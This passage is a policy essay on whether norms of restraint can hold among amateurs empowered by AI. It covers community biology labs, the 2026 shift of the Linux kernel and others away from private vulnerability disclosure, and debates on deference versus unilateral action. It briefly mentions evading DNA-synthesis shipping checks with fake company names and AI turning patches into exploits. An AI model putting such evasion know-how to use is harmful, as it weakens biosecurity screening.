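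Later that year a group called RaDVaC, which had published instructions for making a vaccine and taking it oneself, considered joining. By then the board was no longer active, so JOGL's leaders and two of its members talked to the group informally. Wexler and colleagues heard conflicting accounts of the result. One person said JOGL "shut down" RaDVaC, while another said JOGL declined to work with the group but did not expel it. Either way, RaDVaC's members stopped using the platform. Two interviewees thought the guidelines had made it easier to say no.

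JOGL could refuse RaDVaC a platform but could not withdraw the vaccine instructions, which were on RaDVaC's own website. Church, one of the world's best-known geneticists, took the vaccine himself, so an amateur platform was applying a stricter rule than an eminent professional did.

Mehlman and colleagues think none of the self-experiments they discuss caused serious harm. Zayner and the vaccine makers mainly endangered themselves and any imitators.

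### Why newcomers accepted the rules

The norm spread through places where newcomers had to go for equipment, training or company. One Canadian told Eireiner that you have to "be part of the community to be successful". The codes alone would not have drawn people there. In these places, newcomers learned the rules before they had the skill to do much harm, and somebody could turn them away.

JOGL's small grants had a similar effect. Applicants had to tick a box saying that they had read the safety guidelines and would follow them. Wexler and colleagues interviewed 12 project members, and all eight who had received a grant knew of the guidelines, compared with one of the four who had not. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, although people who apply for grants may also pay more attention to announcements. None of the 12 mentioned using the guidelines, but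 some projects involved no biological samples, and most never got far enough for safety to matter.

Points of entry can also fail when nobody is available to respond to newcomers. Eireiner found dozens of unanswered messages from newcomers on the pages of community laboratories. Some British organisers call these groups "zombie spaces" because they look active but rarely reply. Qualified volunteers were scarce, and teaching one beginner took a lot of their time. By 2022 only two community laboratories in Britain had the official clearance required for genetic modification work.

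Optimists can still point out that amateurs, without employers or a professional licence, built institutions that screened newcomers, taught them and put them beside people who could object. Most of those surveyed worked in shared spaces at least some of the time. Mehlman and colleagues know of no dangerous lapses in community laboratories and judge self-regulation adequate for now. They also argue that strict regulation could drive people into hiding, where nobody would question their plans. When the pandemic came, JOGL's board could write guidelines quickly because many of its members had worked together for years and had a handbook almost ready. This record refutes the fifth premise if the premise means that only a professional career can bring strangers under a norm.

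But many of the amateurs' ties came from the professions. In Eireiner's survey, 76% had or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences. University staff sat on the safety committees, and foundations paid for much of the safety work. Following the rules also meant giving up very little for most members. In the 2013 survey, only 13% had synthesised a gene in the previous two years, and someone who could not make a dangerous virus can easily accept a ban on them. Nobody knows how well the norm would hold among amateurs who could make one.

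Most importantly, a code reaches only people who join the group that adopts it. If 92% of amateurs work in shared spaces, good rules there can prevent most ordinary spills and infections. But where a single release could cause a disaster, safety still depends on the 8% who work elsewhere.

### When the training comes to the newcomer

People could train at home even before AI tutors existed. A *New Yorker* writer with almost no experience of genetics bought a $209 kit from The Odin and made drug-resistant bacteria over a weekend by following the instructions. The result was harmless, since such bacteria were already common. The Canadian company Amino Labs told customers to "let the kits be your mentors!" and promised that its products removed the need for a skilled teacher.

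An AI tutor can do more than a kit because it can answer questions about an experiment that nobody has written instructions for. The trial in which AI gave beginners little measurable help suggests that it does not yet replace an in-person teacher. If it improves, fewer people will need to join a laboratory to learn, and those who still come may want only the equipment or the company. A newcomer whose messages go unanswered for weeks has a reason to try the tutor instead.

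Materials would then become the most important point of entry. Many suppliers deliver only to institutions, and some DNA synthesis companies have agreed to ship only to business addresses. But experimenters told Mehlman and colleagues that they get around these restrictions by inventing a company name. Even an accurate address check does little to spread a norm, because the supplier learns where the package is going but not what the buyer plans to do.

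The tutor could itself help bring a newcomer under the norm by asking what she intends, explaining why others have held back and directing her to a nearby laboratory or a biosafety officer. Somebody would have to answer when she got in touch. Volunteers used to provide that service but gave it up because they couldn't afford the insurance, which an AI developer could afford.

Terms of use are a weaker substitute. Everyone who opens an account must accept them, and the developer can close the accounts of people who break them. JOGL's experience suggests that a tick-box can make people aware of a rule when it comes with something they want and refers to a document about their own work. Someone who accepted general terms months earlier, perhaps to get help with an email, is less likely to remember them when planning an experiment. Terms also do not give users a colleague to consult, and a user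 who dislikes them can switch to an unsupervised open-weight model.

Online communities can supply colleagues, and they can grow quickly. JOGL had about 600 active members within two months of opening its COVID-19 programme. But members can also leave easily, and someone with a good enough AI tutor might not need a group. One of the people Wexler and colleagues interviewed expected that members with an unethical idea would find no support on JOGL and "go off and do their own thing as a secret little group".

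## What AI-assisted bug finders did to private disclosure in 2026

People can use an AI model to look for software flaws without having a laboratory or belonging to a club. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, is an obvious place to look because anyone can read its code. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, said the kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week in about 2024. He said it received about ten a week over the next year, and the extra ones were worthless AI output. From the start of 2026 it received five to ten a day, most of them correct. He added that the team had brought in more maintainers to cope, and that different people now reported the same bugs every day, which had never happened before.

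This case is the closest to a direct test of whether a norm of restraint can hold among AI users. Many people suddenly gained the ability to find bugs, which had mostly belonged to specialists, and the established norm was to report such bugs privately. By the end of May, the kernel's developers were telling them to report the bugs publicly instead.

### From a complaint to a proposal

On 26 April Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed new instructions for people who report kernel bugs. The instructions covered which bugs did not need private handling and what an AI-assisted report had to contain.

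Two days later Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, raised broader concerns on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) worried that AI companies might train later models on what users typed, so that a secret flaw would resurface in a stranger's session. He also worried that if one person could find a flaw with a language model, others could presumably find it with the same model. He was tempted to stop pretending that an embargo on such flaws had any point.

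Jacob Bachmeyer replied that parallel discovery was the bigger risk. A model that finds a bug for someone who wants it fixed can also find it for an attacker, he argued, so maintainers should treat such flaws as already publicly known. Tarreau wrote the next day that he was already working this way more and more. He removed revealing details from the description of a fix and released the fix at once, because users stayed exposed while he waited. He didn't think attackers needed the best models, since a determined person could run a small one several times.

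The worry about training data looks weaker. Greg Dahlman pointed out that the mailing lists allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a large model. Stanley's colleagues put the delay at about six months. Training therefore can't explain why several people report the same bug within days of each other. More likely, similar models find similar bugs in the same code, much as they make similar mistakes on the same questions.

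In a second message, Stanley wrote that his projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but the volume of reports was causing accidents that broke them early. Overworked developers were also using public AI services to write fixes for flaws that were supposed to be secret, and resisted being told to stop. He argued that publishing reports on arrival would let more people help. Some colleagues disagreed, saying that AI services are slow and expensive, so calling a flaw easy to rediscover means only that somebody with enough time and money could find it. Stanley decided to keep using embargoes, but only where necessary.

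Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wanted to go further, and on 6 May he proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI be treated as public. He argued that a bug someone could find with ordinary AI tools was not secret, and that handling it privately only made it harder to fix. He admitted that the state of his inbox might be influencing him. He also called the case for private disclosure "mostly a fiction in the first place", so his support for the rule is weak evidence that AI had changed anything.

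Tarreau's view is more informative because he knew the tools and had reservations. He replied that Torvalds's claim was "only 99.9% true", because finding a bug with AI takes luck and depends on how the person guides the tool, so a reporter might occasionally find something that nobody else would. He wanted an exception for such reporters but could not think how to word it, because most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

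### The Dirty Frag embargo

An embargo collapsed the day after Torvalds made his proposal. In late April a security company had published Copy Fail, a serious kernel flaw it had found using AI. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, saw that the fixes were insufficient. On 30 April he privately reported a related flaw, later called Dirty Frag, which could let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. He planned to publish on 12 May, after Linux distributors had prepared their updates.

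Part of the secret was already public. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) explains that Linux developers often fix such flaws in public without saying why, and tell only a closed group how dangerous they are. On 7 May someone published a working attack. Kim then released his own account at the maintainers' request, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*. No distribution had an update ready, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the rush to produce updates. Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using the flaw.

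LWN, a Linux news site, asked how the flaw had come out early. According to SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a well-known security researcher had publicly pointed to the repair, and SiCk then worked out the flaw from the changed code and wrote an attack. He says he didn't know about the embargo, and he apologised to Kim. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* instead attributes the early disclosure to people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. SiCk's account is first-hand and identifies the exact repair he used, but he claims to explain only one of the attacks in circulation.

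If SiCk is right, nobody broke a promise of secrecy. He doesn't mention using AI, and jericho estimates in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that hundreds and probably thousands of researchers study fixes to open-source software the same way. Dirty Frag is therefore poor evidence of how newcomers with AI tools behave. It better supports the view that an embargo can't keep a flaw secret once the fix is public, which Spectre and Meltdown had already suggested in 2018.

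AI makes this weakness worse. The Decoder reports that security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn published fixes for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. That used to take experienced specialists days.

### The kernel's new rule

On 8 May Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel maintainer, backed Torvalds's proposal. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that publication draws attention to a bug that hardly anyone may know about. He argued that even a flaw anyone could find with AI stays hidden until somebody looks for it. He cited the publicity around Dirty Frag and asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains a finite number of bugs.

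Jonathan Corbet, who handles the kernel's documentation, accepted Tarreau's revised instructions on 12 May, and Torvalds pointed people to them five days later. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to identify a bug to "treat it as public" because, according to the kernel team, such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day."

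The rule still allows some secrecy. Reporters should not publish a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, but should offer it to maintainers privately. Anyone unsure whether something is a security bug should still report it privately. For bugs that are not public, the team can delay releasing a fix by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

The change also had a precedent in an older version of the Linux kernel documentation, which allowed public reports of flaws that were trivial to discover, for example with a widely available scanning tool. The team had in effect decided to treat AI models like those tools.

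Torvalds wrote more bluntly on 17 May that the private list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools. Maintainers spent their time forwarding messages or explaining that somebody had fixed the bug weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* points out that nobody outside a private list can see what others have already sent. Secrecy was therefore causing some of the duplication. Torvalds also asked people reporting bugs to understand them and write fixes.

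### What other projects changed

Other projects had been changing their practices since January, when the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty. The Internet Bug Bounty later stopped paying rewards too, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list*. Ending the payments removed a reason to send reports but did not make the reports public. On 20 May, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, added the developers of three programs that look up internet addresses to the list of overwhelmed maintainers who seemed to agree with Stanley.

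Maintainers still had to deal with the reports after they were published. In June the software security expert David A. Wheeler proposed on Openwall's oss-security mailing list that the many flaws found by AI get a separate public list. Around the start of September, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reported that kernel maintainers were "completely overwhelmed" by the number of flaws.

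GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, considered the kernel's rule "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who might feel they had to fix a published flaw urgently. As a compromise, it cut the time it keeps reports secret from 90 days to 30, starting on 1 August. GNOME (2026) explains that its maintainers usually either fix a flaw within one to three weeks or never fix it, so most of the 90 days achieved nothing. Other contributors sometimes fix the flaw once the report is public.

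GNOME's limit applies to all reports, whether or not the finder used AI, while the kernel's rule depends on people being honest about their methods. Reporters rarely admit to using AI, and reports of flaws found without it had become unusual. But GNOME's system relied on one person, who had tracked all its security reports since 2020. He was tired of the job and planned to stop taking new reports in November, and nobody had yet offered to replace him.

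In November, two large organisations that look for flaws in other people's software shortened their disclosure deadlines. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero had given vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 more to install the fix. It now publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Three days after Google's announcement, Anthropic said it would allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

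| | Earlier rule | Rule announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, bugs found with AI | Private report unless the bug was trivial to discover | Public, except for the code that triggers the bug |
| Linux kernel, other bugs not yet public | Fix delayed by up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases | No change |
| GNOME | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a fix | 90 days in all, falling to 30 by 2028 |
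| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 or 45 days, from January 2027 |

The kernel team kept its rule when it revised the instructions again in November. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the fix for an AI-found bug now goes through the public process, while the full report and the reproducer go privately to the maintainers. The team also promises never to blame reporters who follow this procedure. This matters because the norm relies on reputation, and a finder who published without waiting used to risk such blame. Reporters who ignore the maintainers' messages for seven days do face consequences, according to the title of Rudra (2026), *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*.

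### Did newcomers ignore the norm?

The norm of private reporting could have failed because newcomers ignored it, because so many people followed it that maintainers couldn't cope, or because AI made the bugs too easy to discover. The right response depends on the cause. People who ignore the norm need persuading or restraining, and overworked maintainers need help, but neither remedy is much use if keeping bugs secret no longer protects anybody.

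The evidence that newcomers ignored the norm of private disclosure is the weakest. Everyone who flooded the kernel's private list had reported privately, and most of the reports that GNOME kept confidential came from people using AI. One AI user, writing to oss-security as ROI AI, had sent OpenStack a dozen reports and was dismayed when the project made a serious one public. The sender would not have reported it had they known the project would do this.

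However, a private list contains only reports from people who chose to write to it, so it can't show how many others published a flaw, sold it or did nothing. Tarreau's figures imply at most about 3,650 reports a year, possibly from a small minority of the people who found flaws. Jericho notes that several serious kernel flaws became public that spring without any coordination, but doesn't say that newcomers were responsible. Nobody counted the newcomers among the people who wrote to the list, and some of those people were surely experienced researchers who had started using AI.

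The newcomers largely kept the flaws they found secret, as the norm requires, but often left the hard work of checking them to the maintainers. Private reporting helps when the finder has checked the flaw and stays to answer questions. The kernel team complains of long reports full of invented theoretical dangers, and of finders who can't discuss what they have sent. Most reports to the private list turn out to be about ordinary bugs.

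Surprisingly, many strangers knew where to send a report, and they may have learned this partly from their AI tools. Tarreau remarked in May that AI tools were good at absorbing the kernel's documentation, so reporters mostly followed new instructions. The documentation now includes instructions for the AI assistant itself, which reporters are supposed to have it read before it starts. Someone could therefore follow a norm she has never heard of because her tool has read the rules. Tarreau's remark is one maintainer's impression, but it counts against the argument's fifth premise because it describes a way to spread a norm among people with no membership, reputation or colleagues.

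### Too many reports, or too few secrets

There is plenty of evidence that maintainers had too much to do. Torvalds, Tarreau and Stanley all described the overload from direct experience, and in Stanley's projects it was leading to accidental embargo breaks. The norm of private reporting caused problems because too many people followed it. Each additional person who reported privately added to the work of the few people allowed to read the reports.

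But a flood of incoming reports doesn't explain the decisions in November, because Project Zero and Anthropic mainly send reports. Anthropic said it was seeing more rediscovery, where different people find the same flaw. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes it as saying that a 90-day limit made sense when a flaw could be expected "to stay private for months". Anthropic sells the models that find these flaws and benefits if people think they are powerful, but a shorter deadline also brings it complaints from vendors. Project Zero also expected more rediscovery, and it cited its own workload. It was finding several flaws a week in programs where it had once found a few a year, so it could no longer negotiate over each one.

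Jericho recalls a flaw in Microsoft Windows that at least six parties found independently in 2009. Such parallel discovery now seems to happen more often and more quickly. When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April, he learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The kernel team saw up to three reports of the same bug within two days.

These are striking cases, though, and nobody has published how often a second person also finds a flaw that AI found. ROI AI said OpenStack had not called any of the dozen reports a duplicate, and thought people exaggerated the problem. On the evidence so far, the best explanation for the kernel team changing its rule within weeks is overwork, and for organisations with more staff following six months later, it is parallel discovery.

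### How long a flaw stays secret

A simple model shows why many organisations shortened embargoes instead of abolishing them. Suppose other people independently discover a flaw at an average rate of r times a day. The chance that none of them finds it during an embargo of t days is e^(−rt). The rates in this table are only illustrations.

| Others find the flaw, on average | 7-day embargo | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
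|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 98% | 92% | 78% |
| Once a month | 79% | 37% | 5% |
| Once a week | 37% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| Once a day | 0.1% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

When rediscovery was rare, a 90-day embargo usually ended before anyone else found the flaw. If someone else finds the flaw about once a month, a 90-day embargo will almost always be too long, but a one-week embargo will usually be short enough. At the rate the kernel team saw in its worst cases, no practical embargo would end before someone else found the flaw.

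But another finder does no harm if she also reports the flaw and waits. Suppose someone finds the flaw once a week, and one finder in 20 would attack someone or publish early. A harmful discovery would then happen about once every 20 weeks. The chance of avoiding one would be 95% during a seven-day embargo, 81% during a 30-day embargo, and 53% during a 90-day embargo. Immediate publication, however, reveals the flaw to every attacker who reads the list.

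The case for the kernel's rule therefore depends heavily on how many finders mean harm, which nobody knows because those people don't send reports. Anand asked how many others had found the shop's flaw and kept quiet. If one finder in 20 is dishonest, there is a 43% chance that at least one dishonest finder found it before the eleventh honest report. If one in 100 is, the chance is about 10%.

### The case for keeping embargoes

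Most people get Linux through a distribution such as Debian, whose staff select kernel fixes and pass them on. On 15 May, in an exchange with Greg KH, Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian complained that quiet fixes hide security problems from these staff too. They don't have time to examine every change to every program, so they miss some security fixes if they aren't warned.

In another exchange with Kroah-Hartman, zmanion argued for giving the main distributions a week's notice, reasoning that if the secret leaked, users would be no worse off than if the distributions had heard nothing. This is convincing for a public leak, because everyone can then react. But if attackers were secretly reading the distributions' list, they would get a week's head start that they would not have had with immediate publication. Opponents of advance warnings suspect that such lists do leak, possibly to governments.

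Attackers can now exploit fixes quickly, which is another reason for a short embargo. Project Zero assumes that attackers need almost no time to turn a fix into an attack, and concludes that hiding the details afterwards is pointless. If that is right, it is also more important for users to get the fix as soon as it is public, which distributions can manage only if they hear about the flaw beforehand. The kernel's practice of fixing flaws in public and saying little about them gives skilled attackers a clue while many users are still waiting for the fix.

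Shorter deadlines also put more pressure on the people who write the fixes. Vendors told Project Zero that they might have to handle its reports before more severe ones, and that some might give up trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to burn out. Judging by ROI AI's complaint, some finders may also stop reporting flaws if they expect immediate publication.

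Embargoes have survived, but most are now shorter. The Linux kernel team allows them for bugs that people find without AI, and GNOME, Project Zero and Anthropic still give maintainers weeks or months. In February and March 2026, before the dispute, Openwall recorded embargoes on the private list for Linux distributions of about 12 days for an OpenStack flaw and just over 14 days for a set of kernel flaws.

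OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion about deadlines in June 2025, before the flood of duplicates. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* set no deadline by default, because the company expected AI to find more complex bugs that would take longer to fix. Complex bugs may well take longer to fix, but if other people are finding them too, users will be in danger until the fix arrives.

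### A harm that people can repair

Private reporting is a weak test of restraint, because a newcomer may have wanted to send a report anyway. Thousands of compliant reports do not show that AI users would postpone an experiment they cared about, as the biologists did in 1974.

Private disclosure overloads maintainers because they have to read each report, so their work grows with the number of people who comply. Not every norm of restraint has this problem. If a million people decide not to perform a dangerous experiment, nobody has to process their decisions. That norm would still need near-perfect compliance, but it could not fail simply because too many people followed it.

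The harm from a mistaken rule about disclosure is also mostly recoverable. Attackers used Dirty Frag against people whose systems had no update, and some of that damage may have been permanent. But developers could write a fix, distributions could send it out, and users who installed it were safe from that flaw. The kernel team could also try a new rule in May and adjust it in November. People have no comparable remedy once an engineered pathogen is spreading, because a vaccine takes months at best and can't help those who have already died.

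For the same reason, Torvalds's argument does not carry over to biology. When several people are likely to find the same software flaw, publishing it helps defenders fix it before more attackers find it. Publishing a method for making a dangerous virus would help people make it long before it helped anyone produce a vaccine. If many AI users could work out such a method within days of each other, each would still have good reason to keep it private, and governments would have more reason to control the laboratories and materials needed to use it.

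## Whether the public ought to defer

A norm of restraint that held among millions of AI users would also restrain the people who could have shown it was mistaken. Critics of deference base their objections on history, power, legitimacy and knowledge, and these objections are much stronger for some acts than for others.

### Mavericks who were right

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might be worse off if everyone had always followed their principle of conformity. People now credit much progress to mavericks who did things most of their contemporaries opposed. In their 2013 working paper, they conceded that under the principle, it seems, Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this implication "embarrassing". They left Galileo out of the version published in 2016 but kept the general concession.

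David Hornbein, in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, thinks the concession should have changed their conclusion. His own examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He argues that people already have many reasons not to act alone, such as loyalty to their group and fear of punishment, and that adding another would slow progress in most fields. He accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but he thinks people already understand the dangers there and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor factor. By his argument, anyone who wants restraint should point to a specific harm.

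A list of successes doesn't show how often people who acted alone were right. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that historians and the public may remember the successes better because they were more extreme, even if failures were more common. Hornbein's examples are also quite unlike the release of a pathogen, because Petrov held back on his own and Galileo offered a theory that other people could check and reject.

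In the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues also reply that the mavericks may have been lucky. Luck seems unlikely to last for centuries, but they point out that the mavericks' bets may not have been independent. If 100 people each place a separate bet with a 40% chance of winning, there is only about a 2% chance that more than half of them win. If they all bet on the same roll of a die, with the same 40% chance, they all win 40% of the time. People who defied authority for the sake of science may in effect have shared one bet, that science and innovation would turn out well. This argument is logically sound, but a defender of almost any rule could use it to explain away an awkward record, so it gives little positive reason to conform.

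Their other, more useful reply is that scholars in the past may have deferred far too much to authority, and the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them back towards the right amount of independence. If so, removing the curse while people still defer too much would make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues think that scientists today may have little or no bias against acting alone, since they win prizes for originality. Hornbein thinks the pressure to defer persists, because institutions still punish dissenters by withholding funding and promotion.

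Hornbein may well be right about professionals, but people who work alone with an AI model have no grant or promotion to lose. He also thinks the most important restraint on acting alone is the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and AI tools reduce that difficulty. So even if scientists already hold back too much, AI users may not.

Commenters on Hornbein's post added that some modern technology lets one person cause global, irreversible effects. When one of them asked which older technology had done so, another suggested the printing press. The first replied that a text has no effect unless readers agree with it. That is true of arguments, but instructions for making a weapon can cause harm if even one reader follows them.

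### When the wrong people have the vote

Deference can also strengthen groups that ought to be weaker. The 2013 paper describes a hypothetical cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by leaving. A norm of deference would help the bosses stay together, but society is better off if each leaves whenever it suits him, without considering what the others think.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a real case of the same problem. The government was keeping information from the people most likely to favour publication, such as the American public and opponents of the Vietnam War abroad. They had no access to the papers, so they had no place in the imagined vote that would have kept him quiet.

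One reply is that the principle of conformity covers only people who are trying to serve the common good. A commenter on Hornbein's post pointed out that many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that publication would do harm. The point is fair in Ellsberg's case but risky as a general rule, because anyone who disagrees with her colleagues can persuade herself that they are compromised.

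Bostrom and colleagues prefer to ask who should vote, since Ellsberg might have won if everyone competent to judge, or everyone affected, had voted. They also identify two complications that matter more as groups grow.

If only those able to use a technology can vote on whether to use it, the vote is biased towards using it, because people who decide that it is too dangerous may give up the ability to use it. Kate Adamala, for example, abandoned her work towards a mirror bacterium. If the laboratories able to build one ever voted on whether to do so, she would not have a vote, although she had thought harder about it than most.

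The other complication is that some people may vote without intending to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each cool the planet, one of which will go ahead however the vote turns out. The other four could reasonably exclude that country from the vote. They might be able to identify it, but nobody could identify the AI users who would ignore a vote they had lost.

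### Who decides which risks count

Many historians and social scientists object less to the restraint of the 1970s than to the small group that set its terms. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the main legacy of Asilomar was a model in which scientists govern themselves. The model may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' freedom for a while, but he thinks it has eventually caused distrust.

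Hurlbut had made the argument more fully with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology. Their *CRISPR Democracy* warned against using Asilomar as a model for gene editing. In their account, scientists first narrow the question to the risks they understand best, then ask everyone else to defer to them on those risks. If people raise other concerns, scientists assume those people have misunderstood the science. Studies of such disputes, they say, have repeatedly found instead that the public and the experts disagree about how to live with a technology.

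Genetically modified crops are their main example. The scientists at Asilomar concentrated on keeping organisms inside the laboratory and did not consider deliberate release, because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably. When companies later sold modified crops, opponents organised boycotts and destroyed research plots, and some countries restricted imports. In the United States, activists had to sue to make the authorities follow existing environmental law. Nobody can know whether a broader meeting in 1975 would have prevented any of this, but the scientists' agreement did not settle the matter for farmers and consumers.

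The participants also had their own interests. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy "in private". Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, adds that Berg was horrified to learn a few weeks before the meeting that Stanford and UCSF had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks the scientists' self-regulation would have looked self-serving if this had come out. He also writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme, a subject the organisers had kept off the agenda.

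These are good reasons to distrust a small group of experts who give permission for everyone, but weaker reasons to ignore experts who ask for a halt. The biologists who called for the moratorium in 1974 mostly restricted themselves and their colleagues, and they left time for other people to join the argument. The following year, their colleagues decided which experiments could go ahead, and that decision exposed other people to whatever risk remained. A pause can also hurt outsiders, such as patients who must wait longer for a treatment, but someone can end it if its critics turn out to be right.

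An amateur also can't use this objection to justify acting alone. If 140 scientists were too few to decide for everybody else, so is one person. Most of the critics want more people to take part in decisions and a wider range of harms to count. Taylor and Dewsbury (2019) see official definitions of risk as one of the obstacles to that in *Barriers to inclusive deliberation and democratic governance of genetic technologies*. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019) oppose leaving the global agenda to a single commission convened by scientific academies in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, but neither paper suggests leaving it to individuals who own the equipment.

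A norm's legitimacy affects whether it can spread. A biologist in 1974 could disapprove of Berg's committee and comply anyway, because she needed her colleagues' goodwill. Someone outside the field doesn't need that goodwill, so she will probably ignore the norm if she distrusts the people who announced it.

### How conformity can hide the truth

In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made the student doctors in his Vienna clinic wash their hands. About 10% of the clinic's patients had been dying of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% in the clinic next door, where midwives trained. Deaths fell sharply, but his colleagues elsewhere rejected the practice. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) use the case to introduce a model of scientists who like to do what their colleagues do.

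Each scientist in the model repeatedly chooses between two actions. One succeeds 50% of the time and the other slightly more often, but nobody knows which is better. Scientists see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their estimates accordingly. A scientist then picks the action with the higher score:

score = k(a − b) + estimated success rate

Here a is the number of her connected colleagues who chose that action in the last round, b is the number who chose the other, and k is how strongly she wants to conform. Suppose four colleagues chose the worse action and one chose the better. If k is 0.0005, she switches to the better action once she thinks its success rate is more than 0.3 percentage points higher. If k is 0.1, she needs to think it is more than 60 points higher, which is very unlikely when the true difference is only five points.

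Weatherall and O'Connor ran thousands of simulations in which ten scientists chose between two actions whose success rates differed by five points. When k, the weight the scientists gave to conformity, was 0.0005, the whole group settled on the better action 96% of the time. When k was 0.1, it did so only 55% of the time, little better than chance. With five actions to choose from, strongly conformist groups found the best one 19% of the time, while groups with no conformity found it more than 88% of the time.

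This is awkward for the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", which is supposed to leave people free to disagree. In the model, people learn from what others do. When k was 1, all ten scientists acted alike in 99% of runs but also shared the same belief in only about 16%. The dissenters never tested what they believed, so their colleagues could not learn from them. Weatherall and O'Connor compare them to Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician who knew an early form of smallpox inoculation worked but hesitated to perform it in front of other British doctors.

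Conformity can help when people have little evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor discuss an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which each person receives one piece of private evidence and then hears only other people's opinions. In this setting, following the majority often makes people more accurate because it pools evidence they cannot share directly. An AI user who knows nothing about virology except that most virologists oppose an experiment is in roughly this position. A virologist who can read her colleagues' data has less to gain from copying them.

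The result also depends on failures doing little harm. Scientists in the model can choose the worse action thousands of times and carry on. A community can't learn by repeated trial whether an engineered virus would cause a pandemic, so a norm that prevents people from trying such acts serves its purpose.

A community can also restrict a technique without halting its use completely. Weatherall and O'Connor found that when scientists ignored their colleagues often enough and tried what they believed in themselves, the group generally became more likely to reach the truth. A community that fears a technique can let a few laboratories test it under containment, much as the NIH guidelines did, and relax the rules if the feared hazards don't appear.

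Weatherall and O'Connor warn that many of their detailed results change with the settings, although they found conformity harmful in almost all of them. A deference norm is also narrower than a preference for conformity, since it covers only one kind of act. But if nobody may perform that act under any conditions, the community can't easily find out that the norm is unnecessary.

### To whom would a million people defer?

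*A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that in 1975 only a handful of laboratories could do the research discussed at Asilomar. Experts ran those laboratories, so nobody had to decide whether being able to do the research or understanding it qualified a person to vote. If AI gives a large part of the public the same ability, the people able to do the research will be nearly the same as the people affected by it. Experts would then be a tiny minority of both groups, and their greater knowledge would be their only grounds for asking others to defer.

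A real vote would not reliably reflect what experts know. Suppose a million people can take a harmful step, 1,000 of them are experts, and 90% of the experts recognise the danger. If each of the others independently has a 51% chance of recognising it, the majority will almost certainly reject the step. If the chance is 49%, the majority will almost certainly approve it. The experts have too few votes to change the outcome in either case.

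The voters' judgements would probably not be independent either. One commenter on Hornbein's post imagined a population in which 90% take their opinion from the same guru. A majority vote would then reflect little more than the guru's opinion. If most people asked the same AI model whether a step was safe, the model's developer could have more influence on the result than all the experts.

So the claim of knowledge has to be good enough to justify deference on its own. Jasanoff (2025) contrasts the question of why a few people should rule for the many with the question of why a few should "know for the many". Constitutions explicitly set out who holds power, within what limits, and how others can challenge it, but the terms on which a few people know for the many usually go unstated.

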